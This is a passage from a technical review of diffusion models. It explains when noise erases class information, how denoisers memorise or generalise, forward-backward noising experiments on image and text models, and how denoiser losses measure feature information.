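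The class threshold depends even more on the kind of data. In the two-class example, every pixel carries the same information about the class. But the strongest patterns in photographs are broad areas of light and dark, which may have little to do with the subject. In that case, the largest eigenvalue gives the noise level at which the layout of the picture is lost, and the class may be lost at a much lower level.

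Biroli and colleagues tested their formula on five image datasets, each with two very different classes, such as horses and cars or churches and conference rooms. They trained a network on each dataset, copied its unfinished images, and used a classifier to check whether the finished copies belonged to the same class. In all five, the share of copies that agreed rose from a half to nearly one around the predicted noise level. Λ ranged from 3 to 61, far below the number of pixels. These values come from the first colour channel only and depend on how the pixel values are scaled, so they can't be compared directly with the unit-variance example. The test supports the formula for pairs of classes that look different overall, but is weaker evidence for similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.

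*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* notes that the transition can occur even when the classes have identical means. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* describes a more general criterion, due to Achilli and colleagues, that places the transition where the evidence for one class over the other is about as large as its random fluctuations.

Suppose two classes differ only in contrast, with pixels that have a mean of zero in both but a variance of 1.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. Averaging the pixels can't tell them apart, so a classifier has to measure the total power of the noisy image. With 3,072 pixels, the difference in power between the classes matches the random fluctuations in power at γ ≈ 0.15, which is hundreds of times the threshold for classes with means of ±1.

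At γ = 0.02, a classifier that uses only the statistics of these two classes would be right 56% of the time. Given the same noisy image, a program with a list of 50,000 labelled originals could find the right picture more than 99% of the time and look up its class. Whether the class is recoverable therefore depends on the set of candidates as well as on the noise, and the noise level at which the class disappears is defined only for a given set.

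### Classes built from parts

*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) studies a different kind of class, defined by how small parts fit together. A picture of a snow leopard contains a head and paws, the head contains eyes and ears, and these contain edges. The paper's Random Hierarchy Model represents this structure as a tree. The class at the top is one of v symbols. Each symbol can be written as any of m strings of s symbols on the level below, and no two symbols share a string. After L levels, the tree ends in s^L leaves, which are the data and the only part that noise affects.

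In the researchers' main example, v = 32, s = 2, m = 8 and L = 10, so there are 1,024 leaves. The 32 symbols have 256 spellings in total, out of 1,024 possible pairs, so the fraction of strings that are valid spellings, f, is one quarter.

The belief propagation algorithm calculates the exact posterior for every symbol in the tree. It first assigns probabilities to each leaf based on that leaf's noisy value. Moving up the tree, it calculates each parent's probabilities from the parent's possible spellings and the probabilities of its children. A second pass, from the top down, then updates each symbol with evidence from the rest of the tree. The algorithm uses the true spelling rules, as a perfect denoiser would.

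Sclocchi and colleagues then derive an approximate rule for the upward pass. If p is the probability that the children assign to their correct symbols, averaging over random spelling rules gives the parent

p′ = [ p^s + f (1−p^s)(m−1)/(mv−1) ] / [ p^s + f (1−p^s) ]

When p is close to one, each level multiplies the remaining doubt by about s·f. Any of a parent's s children could be wrong, but a wrong child usually produces an invalid spelling, which exposes the error. Doubt shrinks on the way up the tree if s·f is below one and grows if it is above one. When it grows, even slight noise on the leaves of a very deep tree makes the class unrecoverable.

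In the example, s·f is one half. The rule then has a tipping point at p = 0.293, as the following values show.

| Probability of the correct symbol at the leaves | After 5 levels | At the top, after 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 63% | 97% |
| 25% | 10% | 3% |

With 32 classes, 3% is no better than chance. A small increase in noise at the leaves takes the class from almost certain to completely unknown, and the change is sharper in deeper trees. Running belief propagation without the approximation gave nearly the same results.

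The leaves show no such jump, because each keeps some direct evidence about its own value, which the noise weakens gradually. The correct symbol at a leaf still has a probability of 25%, eight times chance, even though no information about the class remains. A posterior sample at this noise level would usually belong to a different class but reuse some of the original's small parts. Sclocchi and colleagues then looked for this effect in ImageNet photographs.

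A high-level feature is not necessarily a large-scale one, so the prediction need not contradict the rule that noise hides fine detail first, or the remark by Ho and colleagues that only large-scale features survive strong noise. The frequency argument concerns how much power a pattern has, whereas the class in the Random Hierarchy Model depends on precise combinations of many symbols and has no strong pattern of its own. Photographs probably contain both kinds of structure. A bright sky and the colour of an animal below it can both remain visible at noise levels that hide what the animal is.

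### Data made of discrete symbols

Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, ask whether the two thresholds also apply when the noise is discrete. Their data are strings of +1s and −1s. At step s, the forward process flips each value with a small probability, β_s/2. After t steps, a value has its original sign with probability (1+Θ_t)/2, where Θ_t is the product of (1−β_s) over those steps.

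The class transition again comes from a condition on the strongest pattern:

Θ_t² Λ = 1

Θ_t² replaces ᾱ_t, and Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix with its diagonal set to zero. For two classes of 3,072 values with means of +0.5 and −0.5, Λ is about 768 and the transition occurs at Θ_t ≈ 0.036. Each value then has its original sign with a probability of only 51.8%, but together the values still give a useful indication of the class.

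Collapse again follows the random-energy model. If +1 and −1 are equally common and the values are independent, each noisy value carries about Θ_t²/2 nats about its original. A noisy string of 3,072 values then carries too little information to identify its original among 50,000 once Θ_t falls below about 0.084, where 54.2% of the values have the right sign. Since Θ_t² is only 0.007 at that point, the information count gives almost the same threshold as for Gaussian pictures.

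Takahashi and colleagues confirmed their formulas in simulations. They also tested the class transition with networks trained on black-and-white handwritten digits, and tested collapse on data that describe films by tags. For classes of unequal size, their derivation ignores the pull of the larger class. This is reasonable when the noise is strong, but they assume it rather than prove it.

### When a denoiser memorises its training set

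When the candidates are the pictures in a training set, the exact denoiser for that set averages them with the weights w_μ. Sampling with this denoiser always ends at a training picture. As the noise falls, the nearest picture gains weight, so the sampler moves towards it, which increases its weight further.

For 50,000 independent Gaussian pictures of CIFAR-10 size, the choice of training picture is largely settled by about step 700, and the remaining 700 steps only make that picture visible. Delaying collapse until the signal is as strong as the noise would require about 10⁴⁶² training pictures. Biroli and colleagues conclude that, with the exact denoiser, the number of training pictures needed to avoid memorisation grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

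Real networks avoid collapse with far fewer training examples, so they can't be computing the exact average. The researchers had to train on small collections to observe collapse, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures or 200 pictures of churches and conference rooms. The noise level at which these models settled on a training picture agreed well with the entropy condition. When they trained on 40,000 pictures of churches and conference rooms, the model generated new pictures. They warn that a smoother, less exact denoiser might generate realistic pictures in the wrong class proportions, because the score at high noise determines how often each class appears.

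In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) study a denoiser that estimates each pixel from only part of the noisy image, such as a small square around that pixel. It compares this patch with the same patch in every training image, calculates posterior weights, and uses them to average the training values of the pixel. Different pixels can draw on different training images, so the output may not be in the training set.

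Such a denoiser memorises when the information in what each pixel observes exceeds the logarithm of the number of training pictures, and generalises otherwise. One half of this is a standard result: nobody can reliably name one of n pictures with less than ln n nats of information. The other half is new. Hunt and colleagues prove that, for large training sets and high-dimensional observations, the remaining uncertainty about the training picture is

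ln n − I when I < ln n, and zero otherwise

where I is the information the observation carries about a picture from the true distribution. When I is below ln n, many training pictures share the weight, and a second training set from the same source would give nearly the same average.

The patch must therefore shrink as the noise falls. For 50,000 colour pictures with independent pixels of unit variance, the widest patch that avoids memorisation is about 27 pixels at γ = 0.01, 9 pixels at γ = 0.1 and 3 pixels at γ = 1. Hunt and colleagues prove that the maximum width is at least as large when the pixels have the same variance but are correlated, because neighbouring pixels then carry some of the same information.

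A patch can also be too small to denoise well. In one example at γ = 1, the best width was 7 pixels. A 5-pixel patch left out useful surroundings, so the denoiser did badly on both a training picture and a new one. With a 15-pixel patch, it restored the training picture perfectly but failed on the new one.

The researchers checked their formula by measuring the remaining uncertainty for 5-by-5-pixel patches. The measurements matched the theory on two kinds of artificial data for which they could calculate the information exactly. The exact information is unknown for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, so they compared those measurements with the upper bound for Gaussian data of the same covariance. The curves had the predicted shape, rising as the noise fell and levelling off at ln n, and stayed close to or below the bound. This is good evidence for the general pattern but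 a weaker test of the threshold's exact location.

The theory may also explain why large pictures don't need impossibly large training sets. As noise increases in photographs, the patch width that denoising requires grows at nearly the same rate as the width that memorisation allows. Hunt and colleagues estimate that ln n only has to grow as the picture's width to a power between about 0.1 and 0.3. With a power of 0.2, doubling the width would raise the number of pictures needed from 50,000 to about 250,000. For the exact denoiser and independent pixels, doubling the width would quadruple ln n, raising the number from 50,000 to about 6 × 10¹⁸.

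Hunt and colleagues tested how closely trained networks resemble these patch-based denoisers by giving both the same starting noise and comparing the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. They used two common network designs, U-Nets and diffusion transformers, and four datasets. The match was best after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, when the patch-based denoisers typically explained 85% to 93% of the variation in the networks' pictures. Networks trained on separate halves of the data also produced nearly identical pictures at this stage. The match with the denoisers then slowly declined, so the theory describes networks early in training better than finished ones. It also leaves out other tendencies, such as a preference for linear functions, that could also prevent memorisation.

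In a simple Gaussian model, memorisation ends abruptly once there are as many training examples as dimensions, but in trained networks it ends gradually. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained networks of four sizes on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet pictures and estimated how much a generated picture reveals about which training set its network used. Memorisation declined over more than a tenfold range of training-set sizes, and larger networks went on memorising larger sets. Pai and colleagues could fit this gradual change by assuming that some parts of the data are easier to memorise than others. If so, a network can copy some features of its training pictures while generalising about the rest.

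## Experiments that noise an image and then denoise it

Nobody can write down the posterior for a photograph, but a trained diffusion model can draw approximate samples from it. That is enough to test the predictions about class on real images. A forward-backward experiment has four steps:

1. Take a clean image of a known class.
2. Add noise up to a chosen level with the one-jump formula.
3. Run the reverse process from that level, with fresh random noise, to get a new clean image.
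4. Compare the new image with the original, for example by checking whether a classifier assigns both to the same class.

The forum user noised and denoised one photograph and judged the result by eye. Researchers repeat the process with many images and noise levels and plot how often the denoised image belongs to the same class as the original.

### The ideal success rate

With a perfect sampler and true labels, the success rate depends only on the posterior, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, show. Let q_s be the posterior probability that a noisy image came from class s. Of all the originals that could have produced this noisy image, a fraction q_s belong to class s, so the original's label is a random draw from these probabilities. The sampler draws the returned label from the same probabilities, independently of the original.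 Both labels are s with probability q_s², which gives

P(same class) = E Σ_s q_s²

where E is the average over noisy images.

If a clean image determines its class, the success rate is 100% without noise. It never rises as noise increases, and at full noise it falls to 1/L for L equally common classes. That is 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 50% for two equally common classes. If one of two classes makes up 60% of the data, the success rate at full noise is 52%.

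The success rate is usually lower than the accuracy of the best guess. If a noisy image is 90% likely to show a leopard and 10% likely to show a jaguar, guessing "leopard" is right 90% of the time, but the original and returned labels agree only 82% of the time. If the labels agree half the time overall, the best guess is right between 50% and 71% of the time. A change of class therefore doesn't prove that the noise had removed every trace of the original class.

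Liu and colleagues also connect the success rate P to mutual information. With L classes, the remaining uncertainty about the class, in bits, is at least −log₂ P and at most h(P) + (1−P) log₂(L−1), where h(P) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability P. With 1,000 classes and P = 50%, between 1 and 6 of the original 10 bits remain. The range is wide because the same success rate can occur whether the doubt is between two breeds of dog or spread over hundreds of classes.

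### How real experiments differ from the ideal

A classifier that mislabels 20% of clean photographs will have a 20% failure rate before anyone adds noise. The sampler can also distort a picture enough to confuse the classifier, which looks like a loss of class information. Other sampler errors can raise the score instead. For example, a sampler that returns common classes too often will produce extra matches by chance.

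The original and the result may share a feature only because it is common in the training images. Comparing each result with unrelated originals controls for this, since only similarity above that baseline is evidence that information from the original survived the noise.

A 2022 experiment gives a rough idea of the noise level at which a model's training data start to matter. In *On Analyzing Generative and Denoising Capabilities of Diffusion-based Deep Generative Models*, Deja, Kuzina and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 and used it to restore CIFAR-10 images and celebrity faces, which were not in its training data. When they added up to about 10% of the noise steps, the error was almost the same for both. Beyond that, it grew faster for the faces. On a 1,000-step linear schedule, the SNR at 10% of the steps is about 9. With so little noise, the input determines the original so closely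 that training on a different kind of image hardly matters. At higher noise levels, part of the restored image comes from the model rather than the input.

### From portraits to a thousand classes

Ho and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment in 2020 on celebrity portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. They denoised the same noisy image several times and compared the resulting faces with one another. With an exact model, this is equivalent to comparing a result with its original. The faces differed only in fine detail when the noise was low and shared only large-scale features when it was high.

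The researchers also added 500 steps of noise to real portraits, and the model could still reconstruct them well. When they blended two portraits at this noise level and then denoised the result, the pose, skin tone, hairstyle, expression and background changed smoothly from one person's to the other's, though eyewear did not. With 1,000 steps, the model produced new faces. The researchers observed individual pictures and did not numerically measure what survived. Every picture was a face, so the experiments could not show a change from one kind of object to another.

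Sclocchi and colleagues did the experiment on a much larger scale in 2024. They used 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class, and a 1,000-step diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels without class labels. They ran each original and its denoised version through ConvNeXt, an image classifier that has the right class among its top five guesses 96.9% of the time. The early layers of such a network respond to simple local features like edges, and the last layer gives a score for every class.

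At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the network's responses to the two pictures. The similarity is 1 when the responses have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. They first standardised the responses using 50,000 photographs, so that features common to most pictures would not count as similarity.

The early layers changed first, and gradually. The class scores remained similar until about step 500 and then diverged sharply. After that point the order of the layers reversed, and the earliest layers became the most similar. ResNet, another family of classifiers, showed the same pattern. On the linear schedule, the SNR at step 500 is about 0.085, so for a signal of unit variance, the noise's standard deviation is 3.4 times the signal's.

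Some of the denoised pictures seem to reuse parts of the original. A dog became a jaguar with similar paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights. In another series, a leopard became a butterfly with the same colours and black spots. A few such resemblances could be coincidences, so the similarity of the early layers across 10,000 photographs is better evidence of reuse.

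The drop in class similarity may look sharper than it is, because the curves show the most common similarity at each noise level instead of the average. Suppose each denoised image is clearly in either the original class or a new one, and the share in the original class falls gradually from 90% to 10%. The most common similarity would stay high until that share fell to about half, and then drop all at once.

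The researchers also checked whether a classifier's layers are a good measure of simple and abstract features. They trained a classifier on artificial data from their Random Hierarchy Model, for which they could draw exact posterior samples and knew the true features at every level. The classifier's layers showed the same reversal as ConvNeXt's. Favero reports in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) that experiments on language also confirmed the predicted transition.

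### The dispute over what survives strong noise

Sclocchi and colleagues say their results contradict the claim by Ho and colleagues that only large-scale features survive strong noise. In the experiment by Sclocchi and colleagues, the class, a high-level feature, disappeared while low-level features remained.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "large-scale" and "high-level" as the same thing. The features that Ho and colleagues mention, such as pose, skin tone and background, are mostly large areas of light and colour, which the frequency argument predicts will outlast fine detail.

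The same argument can explain why some of the parts that Sclocchi and colleagues examined survived. In the earlier example of a 256 by 256 greyscale picture with a 1/f² spectrum, patterns of up to about 12 cycles across the picture have an SNR above one at step 500. The finest of these patterns has light and dark bands about 10 pixels wide. Real pixels vary less than the example assumes, and with a quarter of the variance the bands would be about 20 pixels wide. Ears, paws and headlights can easily be that large. The early layers of a classifier also respond to the colour and brightness of small patches, which depend partly on the broad pattern around them, so similar responses in those layers don't show that the finest details survived.

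The frequency argument does not explain why the class disappears while these shapes remain. The class may have depended on fine texture that the noise had already removed. The Random Hierarchy Model gives another explanation, in which enough parts survive to be reused but too few to determine what they belonged to. Sclocchi and colleagues show that simple mixtures of Gaussian classes can reproduce the loss of class but not the low-level features that persist after it.

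The two sets of observations are therefore compatible, but the claim that only large-scale features survive is too general if it includes what an image depicts. Ho and colleagues describe faces drawn from the same noisy image as sharing "high-level attributes". That description worked for portraits because the noisy image did not need to contain the information that it showed a face.

### Class errors in newer models

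Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, repeated the experiment with two diffusion transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine information across them using a mechanism called attention. DiT-XL generates images of ImageNet classes at 256 by 256 pixels, and Stable Diffusion 3 medium generates images from text, here at 512 by 512. They ran both models without a class label or prompt, so the noisy image was the only source of information about the original class. They checked the results with a ResNet-50 classifier.

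In these experiments, the noise level is given by a time t that runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The share of denoised images in the wrong class jumped at about t = 0.5 in DiT-XL and very close to t = 1 in Stable Diffusion 3. The squared error per pixel rose smoothly in both models.

The theory predicts that pixel error changes smoothly, because most of it comes from differences in brightness and colour that have little to do with class. A measure based on pixels alone would therefore not show the class transition.

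For DiT-XL, the researchers tested 40 noise levels with 40 random draws of noise at each. If half of the 40 results are wrong, the standard error is 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large jump but too large to measure its width. Unlike the most common similarity, which Sclocchi and colleagues plot, an error rate does not make the change look sharper than it is. However, the standard example is golden retrievers, and other classes could disappear at other noise levels.

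Zhang and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion 3 retains the class at a higher t because it is the more powerful model, and predict that stronger models will generally do the same. But Stable Diffusion 3 and DiT-XL probably define t differently. Stable Diffusion 3 mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1−t) x₀ + t ε, which gives an SNR of ((1−t)/t)². If t for DiT-XL is the fraction of steps completed on the linear schedule, the same t means much more noise in DiT-XL than in Stable Diffusion 3.

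| t | SNR on the linear schedule | SNR with straight-line mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.0015 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |

DiT-XL's threshold of 0.5 would then correspond to about 0.77 in Stable Diffusion 3, so the choice of scale explains much of the apparent difference. The larger images also help, because they have four times as many pixels to pool. A stronger model can raise the threshold only if the weaker one used the noisy image poorly, and never beyond the limit set by the posterior.

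### Local and global denoisers

A golden retriever and a golden British Shorthair cat can have such similar fur that a small patch may not be enough to tell them apart, although the shape of the whole animal is. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether the class transition is also the stage at which denoising depends most on combining information from distant parts of the image.

Local versions of both models let each patch use image information only from patches within a set distance. They also lost the class abruptly, but at lower noise than the full models. As the distance increased, this noise threshold approached that of the full model. The restriction is imperfect because information can still travel from patch to patch over several layers, so a strictly local denoiser would probably do worse.

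Liu and colleagues found a similar effect by changing the image instead of the network. They took 100 ImageNet photographs from different classes and ran the experiment on the whole picture, on a 128-pixel crop and on a 64-pixel crop that showed the object. The class similarity dropped first for the smallest crop and last for the whole picture. The crops were enlarged to 256 pixels before noise was added, so each original pixel in the smallest crop had roughly 16 noisy readings. That should have made its class easier to recover, which makes the early loss more surprising. But the model may have handled enlarged crops poorly because it was trained on whole pictures.

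The same paper explains why the two effects should occur together. Let A be a patch, B its surroundings and C the rest of the picture. The conditional mutual information I(A; C | B) is what C reveals about A beyond what B already does. If the class S accounts for at least a fraction α of this information at every noise level, then

α · I(A; C | B) ≤ the smaller of I(S; A, B, C) and H(S | B)

where all the image parts are noisy. When there is little noise, the surroundings already identify the class, so the uncertainty H(S | B) is small. When there is a lot, even the whole picture reveals almost nothing about the class, so I(S; A, B, C) is small. Distant parts can therefore matter only in between, while the class is visible in the whole picture but uncertain from the surroundings alone.

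The proof depends on the assumption about α, which Liu and colleagues could test only indirectly. In Stable Diffusion 3, they compared the predictions of the full model with those of a local version, with and without a text description of the scene. A 5-word description reduced the difference between the predictions by 21%, and one of 35 to 39 words by 24%. This supports the idea that knowing the content makes distant parts of the image less important, but about three quarters of the difference remained.

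Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the class label and distant patches changed DiT-XL's prediction at each noise level. Both effects were largest near t = 0.2, well below the class threshold of 0.5. They conclude that the model uses the label and distant patches at noise levels where they aren't necessary. The units used to measure the effects may explain part of the gap between 0.2 and 0.5. On the linear schedule, the same change in the estimated image is about five times as large at step 200 as at step 500 when expressed as a change in the predicted noise, and about eight times as large when expressed as a change in the score.

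Their other tests avoid this problem by judging only the finished pictures. When they gave DiT-XL the label "golden retriever" only between t = 0.2 and 0.7, the model produced a recognisable dog. When they gave it the label only outside that interval, the result was much worse. In a finer test, the label was most useful in a short window starting at about t = 0.4.

When a local denoiser handled the other steps, the full denoiser was also most useful around t = 0.4. Using the local denoiser throughout produced several small dogs that merged into one another. In these interventions, the class was chosen and distant information was needed near the middle of the process, consistent with DiT-XL's forward-backward threshold.

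### Many rounds of noise

Adding a little noise to an image and then denoising it changes the image only slightly, but the changes can build up over repeated rounds. In *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) use each denoised image as the starting point for the next round. If the model is exact and the starting images are drawn from the data distribution, a round turns image x into image x′ as often as it turns x′ into x. The images therefore keep the distribution of real data after any number of rounds, even as they lose information about the first image.

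For Gaussian data, the rate of forgetting has a simple formula. If a wave pattern has variance λ_k, its correlation with the original after n rounds is

(γλ_k / (1+γλ_k))ⁿ

The table applies this to the 256 by 256 greyscale pictures and shows how many rounds it takes for the correlation to fall to 37%.

| Noise added in each round | 1 cycle across the picture | 10 cycles | 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
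| 100 steps | 16,000 rounds | 160 | 7 |
| 400 steps | 460 | 5 | under 1 |
| 800 steps | 3 | under 1 | under 1 |

Broad patterns last longer than fine ones at every noise level. If a network's deep layers responded mainly to broad patterns, they should therefore always retain information about the original image longest.

Kang and colleagues tested this on 20 ImageNet photographs with the kind of model that Sclocchi and colleagues had used. They ran 20 chains of 100 rounds for each photograph and noise level, and compared every image with the original at 40 layers of ConvNeXt. With 100 steps of noise per round, similarity to the original fell quickly in the early layers and much more slowly in the deep layers. With 400 steps, it fell faster in all the layers, and the differences between them narrowed. With 800 steps, it fell slightly faster in the deep layers than in the early ones.

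The reversal agrees with the single-round experiment and is hard to explain by frequency alone. For images, though, the effect is small, comes from a small sample, and appears where nearly all similarity to the original is gone. The slow loss of deep features at low noise is much clearer.

The Random Hierarchy Model suggests why mild noise has so little effect on abstract features. If each round hides and redraws only one leaf of the tree, the exact sampler has few alternatives to the original symbol, because most single changes break a spelling rule. Kang and colleagues estimate that, with two symbols per spelling and a very deep tree, the chain can reach only a small group of related strings when fewer than about 40% of possible pairs are valid, even after unlimited rounds. Hiding several leaves at once lets the chain leave this group, because the sampler can change matching parts together.

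The researchers looked for the same behaviour in text, using a language model that fills in masked tokens to regenerate parts of 256 passages, each 128 tokens long. They then compared the results with the originals using the layers of another language model, Mistral 7B. When each round masked only a few tokens, the representations in Mistral's deeper layers generally stayed close to those of the original over more rounds. After a single round with about 80% of the tokens masked, the shallower layers stayed closer instead. A second masked-text model gave a similar result.

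Kang and colleagues interpret the slow change under light masking as a sign that chains can get trapped in text too, but their chains were too short to distinguish a trapped chain from a slow one. After about 300 masked tokens in total, or a little over two per position, the model's errors had accumulated and the text began to turn into nonsense. Image chains can accumulate errors in the same way, so when a picture drifts away from its original over 100 rounds, the drift may reflect the model's errors as well as the variety of the posterior.

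## Measurements of information with trained denoisers

In a forward-backward experiment, researchers use the finished image to infer what survived the noise, so the sampler's errors affect the answer. They can avoid the sampler by measuring a denoiser's average error at each noise level, which developers already record during training. This error gives the amount of information in the noisy image. Comparing two denoisers then shows how much of that information concerns a chosen feature, such as the class.

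### From a loss curve to bits

By the I-MMSE identity, raising γ adds information at a rate of half the best denoiser's squared error. To apply this to a real network, a researcher takes images from outside the training set, adds noise at many SNRs and records the network's average squared error at each. The SNRs span several powers of ten, so it is convenient to measure information per unit of ln γ:

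dI/d(ln γ) = ½ γ · mmse(γ)

The quantity γ · mmse(γ) is the smallest possible squared error in the noise estimate, summed over all pixels. Half the loss of a network that predicts noise, summed the same way, therefore estimates how fast information grows with the natural logarithm of the SNR. Each doubling of the SNR adds a number of bits equal to about half the total squared error. For example, a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so if the squared error in the noise estimate averages 0.01 per value, doubling the SNR adds about 980 bits.

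### Giving the denoiser a feature

Those 980 bits could describe the subject of the picture or the grain of a wall. To separate them, a researcher trains a second denoiser that receives a feature F of the original, such as its class label, along with the noisy image. F affects the noisy image only through x₀, so the information splits into two parts:

I(x₀; y_γ) = I(F; y_γ) + I(x₀; y_γ | F)

Applying I-MMSE to the two terms that contain x₀ gives

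dI(F; y_γ)/dγ = ½ [ mmse(γ) − mmse(γ | F) ]

where mmse(γ | F) is the error of the best denoiser that receives F.

Suppose, for example, that a value is the sum of F and an unrelated remainder, both Gaussian with variance ½.

| γ | Error without F | Error with F | Information about F gained per doubling of γ, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.498 | 0.002 |
| 1.41 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.086 |
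| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.005 |

Knowing F helps most when the noise is strong, but doubling a very small γ adds little information. When the noise is weak, the noisy value already contains almost all the information F would add. The gain per doubling therefore peaks in between, at γ ≈ 1.41. The peak's position depends on using a logarithmic scale; per unit of γ, the gain is highest at γ = 0.

The last row also shows how an imperfect denoiser can distort the measurement. The two errors differ by only 1%, so the measured information disappears if the error of the network that receives F is 1% above the minimum, and doubles if the other network's error is. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

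An equivalent formula uses the distance between the two estimates of the clean image:

dI(F; y_γ)/dγ = ½ E‖ x̂₀(y_γ, F) − x̂₀(y_γ) ‖²

For perfect denoisers, this equals the difference in errors, by the same argument that splits the training loss in two. It fluctuates less from sample to sample and can't be negative. But with real networks, it counts any disagreement between them as information, even disagreement unrelated to F. *MMG* (2025) tests both versions as general estimators of mutual information. It obtained stable results on 39 of 40 benchmark tasks and found that the better version depends on the amount of information.

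Premkumar tested two networks on Gaussian data with almost no variation in some directions. Both networks estimated the total information poorly, but the difference between their estimates gave the correct amount of information about the feature, because they made nearly the same errors, which cancelled. The estimate got worse when the data varied even less in those directions.

### Coarse and fine frequencies

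In *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues used the difference in errors to find the noise levels at which different features of an image become readable.

The features being compared often overlap. An animal's silhouette, for instance, may reveal its species, so measuring the two features separately would count the shared information twice. Pan and colleagues therefore add features one at a time and measure how much each reduces the error of a denoiser that already has the earlier ones.

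They split MNIST digits into 17 frequency bands. When they measured each band separately, the curves overlapped heavily. When they added the bands from coarse to fine, the peaks followed that order, with the coarsest at the lowest SNR. CIFAR-10 images split into 12 bands showed the same order. In the fitted curves, a middle band peaks at γ ≈ 1.3 and a fine band at γ ≈ 31, or about steps 230 and 50 of the linear schedule. So the coarse bands stay readable at higher noise, as the frequency argument predicts.

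The measurement is hardest at low noise, where the errors are small and the networks fall short of the optimum. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the difference in errors over the reliable range and extended it beyond that range. When they instead fitted the two error curves separately and subtracted them, they got information estimates of around −100,000 nats, although mutual information can't be negative.

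The frequency features also had to be blurred slightly with noise, because an exact brightness has infinitely many digits and an image therefore carries infinite information about it. Without the blur, the measured totals over the tested SNRs hardly changed, but the fit for one fine band peaked at an SNR of 10¹².

### Class, outline and edges

The next experiment used ImageNet pictures and three features: the class label, a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object, and the edges inside that mask. Pan and colleagues made the masks automatically and kept the 485 classes where this worked for at least 95% of the pictures. They fine-tuned published models in stages, adding the class, then the mask, then the edges.

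They repeated the experiment in four representations, adding noise either to the pixels or to one of three codes that separate networks compute from the pixels. SDVAE, the code used by Stable Diffusion, is designed so that the picture can be reconstructed accurately from few numbers. VAVAE is similar, but its training also aligns it with the features of an image-recognition network. RAE uses the features of such a network, DINOv2, directly.

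| Representation | Numbers per picture | Order of the peaks, from high noise to low | Best FID in a separate training test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 196,608 | mask before class | 78.51 |
| SDVAE | 4,096 | departs from class, mask, edges | 30.83 |
| VAVAE | 8,192 | class first, mask and edges overlapping | 21.16 |
| RAE | 196,608 | class, mask, edges | 8.39 |

In pixel space, information about the mask survives more noise than information about the class, even though the class came first in the chain and so received credit for anything the two share. Only RAE gives the order people usually mean when they say that meaning outlasts detail, with class information surviving more noise than mask information. Its code contains exactly as many numbers as the pixels do, so compression does not explain this order.

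The high-noise limit suggests why the representation matters. At γ = 0, the best denoiser without the feature returns the overall mean, and the one with the feature returns the mean for that feature value. The difference in their errors is the variance that the feature explains, so for small γ

I(F; y_γ) ≈ (γ/2) · (variance explained by F)

Under very strong noise, the feature that explains the most variance is therefore the most readable. A photograph's class explains fairly little of the variance in its pixels, because dogs, for example, come in many colours and positions. DINOv2's features group pictures by content much better than pixels do, so the class probably explains more of their variance. Whether an image's meaning stays readable at higher noise levels than its details therefore depends on whether the noise is added to pixels or to features such as DINOv2's.

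The heights of the curves are also easy to misread. A label with 485 possible values can provide at most 8.9 bits, but a mask can provide far more, so a higher curve for the mask doesn't mean that most of the mask is readable.

Pan and colleagues checked how stable the RAE peaks were. The table lists the peaks' positions as log-SNRs, where lower values mean more noise. The "small" and "large" models have about 132 million and 842 million parameters.

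| Model | Order of adding features | Class | Mask | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 20 epochs | class, mask, edges | −5.00 | −3.50 | −2.00 |
| Small, 40 epochs | class, mask, edges | −3.75 | −2.75 | −1.50 |
| Small, 60 and 80 epochs | class, mask, edges | −3.75 | −2.75 | −1.75 |
| Large | class, mask, edges | −3.75 | −2.75 | −1.75 |
| Large | mask, class, edges | −4.00 | −3.25 | −1.75 |

If these are natural logarithms, as in the paper's formulas, the large model's peaks are at SNRs of about 0.024, 0.064 and 0.17. An undertrained network can misplace a peak. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the class peak was at an SNR about 3.5 times too low. Adding the mask before the class brought their peaks closer together but did not reverse the order of the peaks. The researchers ran this check only on RAE, so it is unknown whether the pixel result depends on which is added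 first.

The pixel curve for edges is less certain. The average validation error was 0.0518 with the class and mask, and 0.0516 after adding edges. Changing only how the network receives the edge map altered the error by about 0.0003, at least as much as adding the edges did. The mask had a bigger effect, reducing the error from 0.0540 to 0.0518. The researchers trained each model only once, and they report that training from scratch can lead to different conclusions than starting from a published model.

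The representations with a cleaner order also trained faster. The FID scores in the first table come from networks of the same size trained for up to 200 epochs. This is weak evidence that the order causes the faster training, because there are only four representations and they differ in many other ways. Pan and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### When the model settles on a class

*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) measures how much uncertainty about the class remains at each noise level. That uncertainty equals the total uncertainty minus the information I(F; y_γ), so it changes fastest at the noise levels where the information curve peaks.

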